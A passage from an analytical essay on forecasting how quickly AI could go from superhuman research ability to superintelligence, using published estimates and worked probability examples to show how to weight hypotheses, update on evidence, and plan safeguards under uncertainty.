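| Halstead, mid-2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | 3 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

These calculations leave out retraining time and the forecasters' other disagreements, so they aren't anyone's forecast. They show that some figures from people who work closely together, with the same data, imply acceleration while others imply slowdown. Lifland's figure already implies slowdown, and a modest fall in the rate above human level would make the others imply it too, about 16 percent from Kokotajlo's figure and 12 percent from Halstead's.

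In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland gives a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with about a 20 percent chance that the step takes more than ten. He seems to have recorded it before the spring revision, since he still puts automated coding in 2032. He also warns against subtracting one median date from another. His median for superintelligence was 2036, four years after his median for automated coding, although his median for the step was two years. Both dates have a long tail of late possibilities, and when such uncertainties are added, the median of the total is later than the sum of the medians.

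### Where the models put the ceiling

Modellers also have to decide how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, the default limit is 10,000 times the software efficiency at the model's starting date, or about 13 doublings. The default in Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is 10¹², or about 40 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who compare the two, consider 10,000 far too low.

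The human brain gives some reason to agree with them. Forethought roughly estimated that people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than language models. If that is right, a limit of 10,000 is too low, because it would stop software at a tenth of the efficiency the brain already achieves. There is no comparable example to support the limit of 10¹².

A distant limit doesn't guarantee a large explosion. Davidson's model gave a 65 percent chance that software progress would sustain its own acceleration after AI took over the research. In the median such case, effective compute grew by a factor of only 100 to 1,000 before the acceleration ended, because *r* falls as software approaches its limit. Erdil and his co-author Barnett expected less growth, arguing that *r* is probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data, and that even if it starts above 1, the gain would be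 less than tenfold.

Davidson's best guess for *r* was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, whereas the 2025 takeoff forecast implies about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the gap mainly to how one counts new abilities. Davidson measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old system. They would also consider how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new system, which could be a far larger number. As an example, they say Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without equalling the best chess engines. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this, but they think the adjustment is too small.

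Their argument identifies a real gap in the data, since efficiency at old tasks may understate progress towards new ones. It also makes *r* depend on that progress, which is the hardest thing to measure. Carlsen's case shows that an old method can be hopeless at a new level, but not how much research it takes to find one that works.

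## How to put the doubt into a takeoff forecast

A forecaster who worries about the missing example can give separate probabilities to three hypotheses: AI may keep improving beyond the best people much as it did before, progress may become far harder, or it may stop. Doubling every estimate of how long takeoff will last would misrepresent the worry, since nobody who raises it thinks that progress will certainly take twice as long.

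Forecasters in other fields do the same when they aren't sure which model is right. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that averaging several models can give more reliable forecasts than picking the best one. The choice of model can matter a great deal in AI forecasting. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can do is easier than the last.

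### Three hypotheses about one step

The step from SAR to SIAR is a convenient example because Kokotajlo and Lifland published figures for it. The weights below are illustrative and aren't anyone's forecast.

- **Steady:** there is no special difficulty above the best researcher, and the step takes 19 human-only years. Weight 0.65.
- **Harder:** the step takes 380 human-only years, the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval. Weight 0.30.
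- **Ceiling:** AI's research ability levels off below SIAR, so the step never finishes. Weight 0.05.

With a progress multiplier that rises from 25 to 250, the steady case takes about 0.30 calendar years and the harder one about 5.9. (Kokotajlo and Lifland print 56 years as the upper end for this step, but the dates in their own table of milestones fit about 6.)

The doubt lowers the chance of finishing within a year from 100 percent to 65 percent. The median stays at 0.30 years, the same as if the steady hypothesis were certain. The mean is infinite, because even a one-in-a-million chance of never finishing would make it so. Without the ceiling hypothesis, the mean is 2.1 years, which is far from what either remaining hypothesis predicts. It is therefore better to average the probabilities than the durations.

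Changing the weights shows when the median responds:

| Steady | Harder | Ceiling | Chance within a year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.30 years |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 65% | 0.30 years |
| 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.30 years |
| 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 49% | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 25% | Never |

The median jumps only when the combined probability of the harder and ceiling hypotheses passes one half. If one forecaster gives the steady hypothesis 51 percent and another gives it 49 percent, they agree about almost everything, but the first reports a median of under four months and the second a median of nearly six years.

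A realistic hypothesis covers a range of times, which makes the jump in the median less abrupt. Suppose the times under the steady and harder hypotheses each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the figures above. With the original weights, the median is 0.56 years and the chance of finishing within a year is 60 percent. Lowering the weight on the steady hypothesis from 51 to 49 percent moves the median only from about 1.2 to 1.5 years.

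### Combining methods and adding corrections

The AI Futures Project combines forecasts by averaging probabilities. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses three methods to forecast when coding will be automated, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on AI companies' revenue, and on the length of the tasks AI can do. Each forecaster chose how much weight to give each method. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident.

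Some extra confidence is reasonable, but all three methods feed into the same model of how AI develops, so an error in that model could shift all three dates together. *Forecast combinations* notes that some ways of combining forecasts allow for such correlations and others ignore them. It adds that researchers understand less about combining whole probability distributions than about combining single numbers.

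Correcting for what a model leaves out can also remove some of the doubt by accident. Halstead thought AI might speed up chip production, which his model doesn't include. So he capped the time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, choosing at random between two years, five years, ten years and no cap. He also applied a six-month minimum with 25 percent probability, in case the model had missed some delays.

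In the three-hypothesis example, the same random cap would cut the chance that the step takes more than five years from 35 percent to 17.5 percent, and the chance that it never finishes from 5 percent to 1.25 percent. The cap makes sense for the harder hypothesis, since more chips could help with a hard problem. But a forecaster should leave the ceiling hypothesis uncapped, because more chips wouldn't raise a true ceiling.

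### When harder problems also mean less help

In the calculations so far, the multiplier rises to 250 under both the steady and the harder hypotheses. But if the step is harder because research taste is hard to improve, the multiplier may also stop rising. 380 human-only years take about 15 calendar years instead of 5.9 if the multiplier stays at 25.

Treating difficulty and speed-up as independent hides this. The table compares two forecasts that each give a 30 percent chance that the multiplier stays at 25. In the first, that chance is the same whatever the difficulty. In the second, the multiplier stays at 25 if and only if the harder hypothesis is true.

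| Time for the step | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 years | 45.5% | 65% |
| 0.76 years | 19.5% | 0 |
| 5.9 years | 21% | 0 |
| 15 years | 9% | 30% |
| Never | 5% | 5% |

Both forecasts give a 65 percent chance of finishing within a year, but the chance of taking more than ten years is 14 percent in the independent forecast and 35 percent in the linked one. Multiplying 30 percent by 30 percent makes the worst combination look rare, when a single cause could produce both problems. The link also lowers the median from 0.76 years to 0.30, because the slow multiplier then applies only to cases that were already slow.

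In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they hadn't had time to model uncertainty about the multipliers. AI Futures Project's later model links some of its inputs, including how fast AI improves at coding and at research taste. As a result, simulations that reach superhuman coding early also tend to have faster takeoffs. Among those that reach it in 2027, 35 percent then accelerate more sharply than in the 2025 forecast, compared with about 17 percent of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early coding and fast takeoff really go together, because if automated coding comes late, developers will have far more chips, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

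### Updating on early results

Suppose AI passes the best human researchers and progress holds its pace for some way beyond them. Let the chance of seeing this be 0.8 under the steady hypothesis, 0.2 under the harder one and 0.05 under the ceiling. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of the steady hypothesis is

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.8}{0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.30 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.52}{0.5825} \approx 0.89$$

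The probability of the harder hypothesis falls to about 0.10, and that of the ceiling to 0.004. The median is still 0.30 years, but the chance of finishing within a year rises from 65 to 89 percent.

If progress fails to hold its pace, the likelihoods are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95, and the weights become about 0.31, 0.57 and 0.11. The median then rises to 5.9 years. The forecast also becomes less certain, since no hypothesis is as probable as the steady one was at the start. According to a reply on AI Futures Project's blog, signs that automated coding will arrive later can likewise reduce confidence by spreading the probability over more years.

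The rise to 89 percent assumes that any special difficulty would show up soon after AI passes the best human, but it could begin at a higher level of ability. Suppose half the weight of the harder hypothesis belongs to a difficulty that begins halfway to SIAR, and the ceiling is just below SIAR. Steady progress at first would then have a likelihood of 0.8 under either of these, the same as under the steady hypothesis.

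| Hypothesis | Before | After early success, if difficulty would begin at human level | After early success, if some of it could begin later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 65% | 89% | 73% |
| Harder | 30% | 10% | 21% |
| Ceiling | 5% | 0.4% | 5.6% |

In the last column, early success even makes the ceiling slightly more likely, because success was more probable under this ceiling than on average across the hypotheses. Progress up to some level is evidence against obstacles below that level but only weak evidence about obstacles above it, so any forecast for the further step to ASI needs its own weights.

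AI's progress in one skill may also be weak evidence about its progress in another. A computer can check the proofs of the theorems that AI proved in 2026, whereas SIAR depends heavily on research taste. Lifland said on AXRP that almost nobody has publicly studied how fast AI improves at research taste, and suggested testing how well AI predicts the results of experiments.

Counting related successes as independent evidence can also lead to overconfidence. A second success with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of the steady hypothesis from 89 to 97 percent only if it were independent of the first.

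### Common mistakes

A forecaster can easily count the doubt twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland already allowed for research getting harder, and their range for this step includes a 10 percent chance of more than 380 human-only years. Keeping that range and adding the harder hypothesis with a 30 percent weight raises the chance of more than 380 years to 37 percent. The three-hypothesis example avoids this by replacing their range.

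General allowances for error can cause the same problem. Lifland put automated coding later than his model did, partly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He thinks such mistakes would probably make takeoff slower too, but in his takeoff forecast he treated faster chip production as the larger effect. Anyone adding a penalty for the missing example to his forecast should first check which adjustments he has already made.

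Another mistake is to apply the doubt to the date of human-level AI. There are plenty of human examples up to the level of SAR, so the lack of them above that level is no reason to expect SAR later. If SAR arrives in January 2030, the example gives a 65 percent chance that SIAR arrives that April and a 30 percent chance that it arrives around the end of 2035. METR describes its model as a forecast of when automated coding or SAR arrives, not of the time from SAR to ASI.

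Nobody has shown that SIAR is possible or that there is a ceiling below it, and a forecaster can't derive a probability for either from the lack of proof. Raising the probability of a ceiling from 5 percent to 50 percent would take evidence that is 19 times as likely if there is a ceiling as if there is none. The absence of higher minds in nature is far weaker evidence than that.

Many people report only the median of their forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord discusses Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was four years away, but Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that it would take less than one year and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean between three and five.

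Lifland's warning against subtracting medians also applies to adding them. Suppose the step from SIAR to ASI had the same times and weights as the step before it. The two medians would add up to 0.6 years. But if the steps are independent, the chance that both are fast is only 42 percent, and the median for the two steps together is 6.2 years. That median is 0.6 years only if the same hypothesis has to be true of both steps. Genewein and colleagues warn that a mean or median may be of little use to decision-makers when growth could be explosive. The chances of finishing within one year and within ten, here 65 and 95 percent, are more useful.

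### Planning for both

A planner with this forecast should prepare for both a step of a few months and one of many years. Planning for a compromise of two years would mean preparing for something that none of the hypotheses predicts. Planning only for the most convenient outcome would be worse. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists 14 common errors, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

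For some decisions, the exact weights hardly matter. Suppose preparing a safeguard takes 1 unit of resources, and going without it in a fast takeoff loses 10 units. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 65 percent, the expected loss without the safeguard is 6.5 units. Preparing is worthwhile as long as that chance is above 10 percent, so even someone who thinks the harder hypothesis is much more likely than the steady one should prepare. If the safeguard takes a year to build, work has to begin before SAR arrives, because waiting until SAR would be too late in 65 percent of cases.

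Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. They recommend basing security policies on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building tests for it too early. Technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI are useful on any timeline. But they warn that, taken to extremes, the argument for preparing early can justify almost any spending on precautions, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage useful research.

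Slow projects can still be worthwhile. One that starts when SAR arrives and takes three years will finish before SIAR in only 35 percent of cases. If it is useless after SIAR, it has to do about three times as much good when it finishes in time to match an immediate project of the same cost. Ord says a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, which matters little if it would otherwise do ten times as much good. He wants governments and the AI safety community to together prepare for every plausible date, while individuals specialise in what they do best. One online commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepts a wide range of dates but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. Ord and the commenter could both be right about the probabilities and still disagree about where extra work does the most good.

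Planners should also decide in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They think annual reviews would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. Annual reviews would also be too slow under the steady hypothesis, because the whole step would take less than four months.

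The passage of time is also evidence. If SIAR hasn't arrived a year after SAR, that rules out the steady hypothesis in the simple example and leaves 86 percent for the harder hypothesis and 14 percent for the ceiling. If each hypothesis allowed a range of times, the change would be less complete, but a planner would still have good reason to move money from emergency measures to projects that take years.
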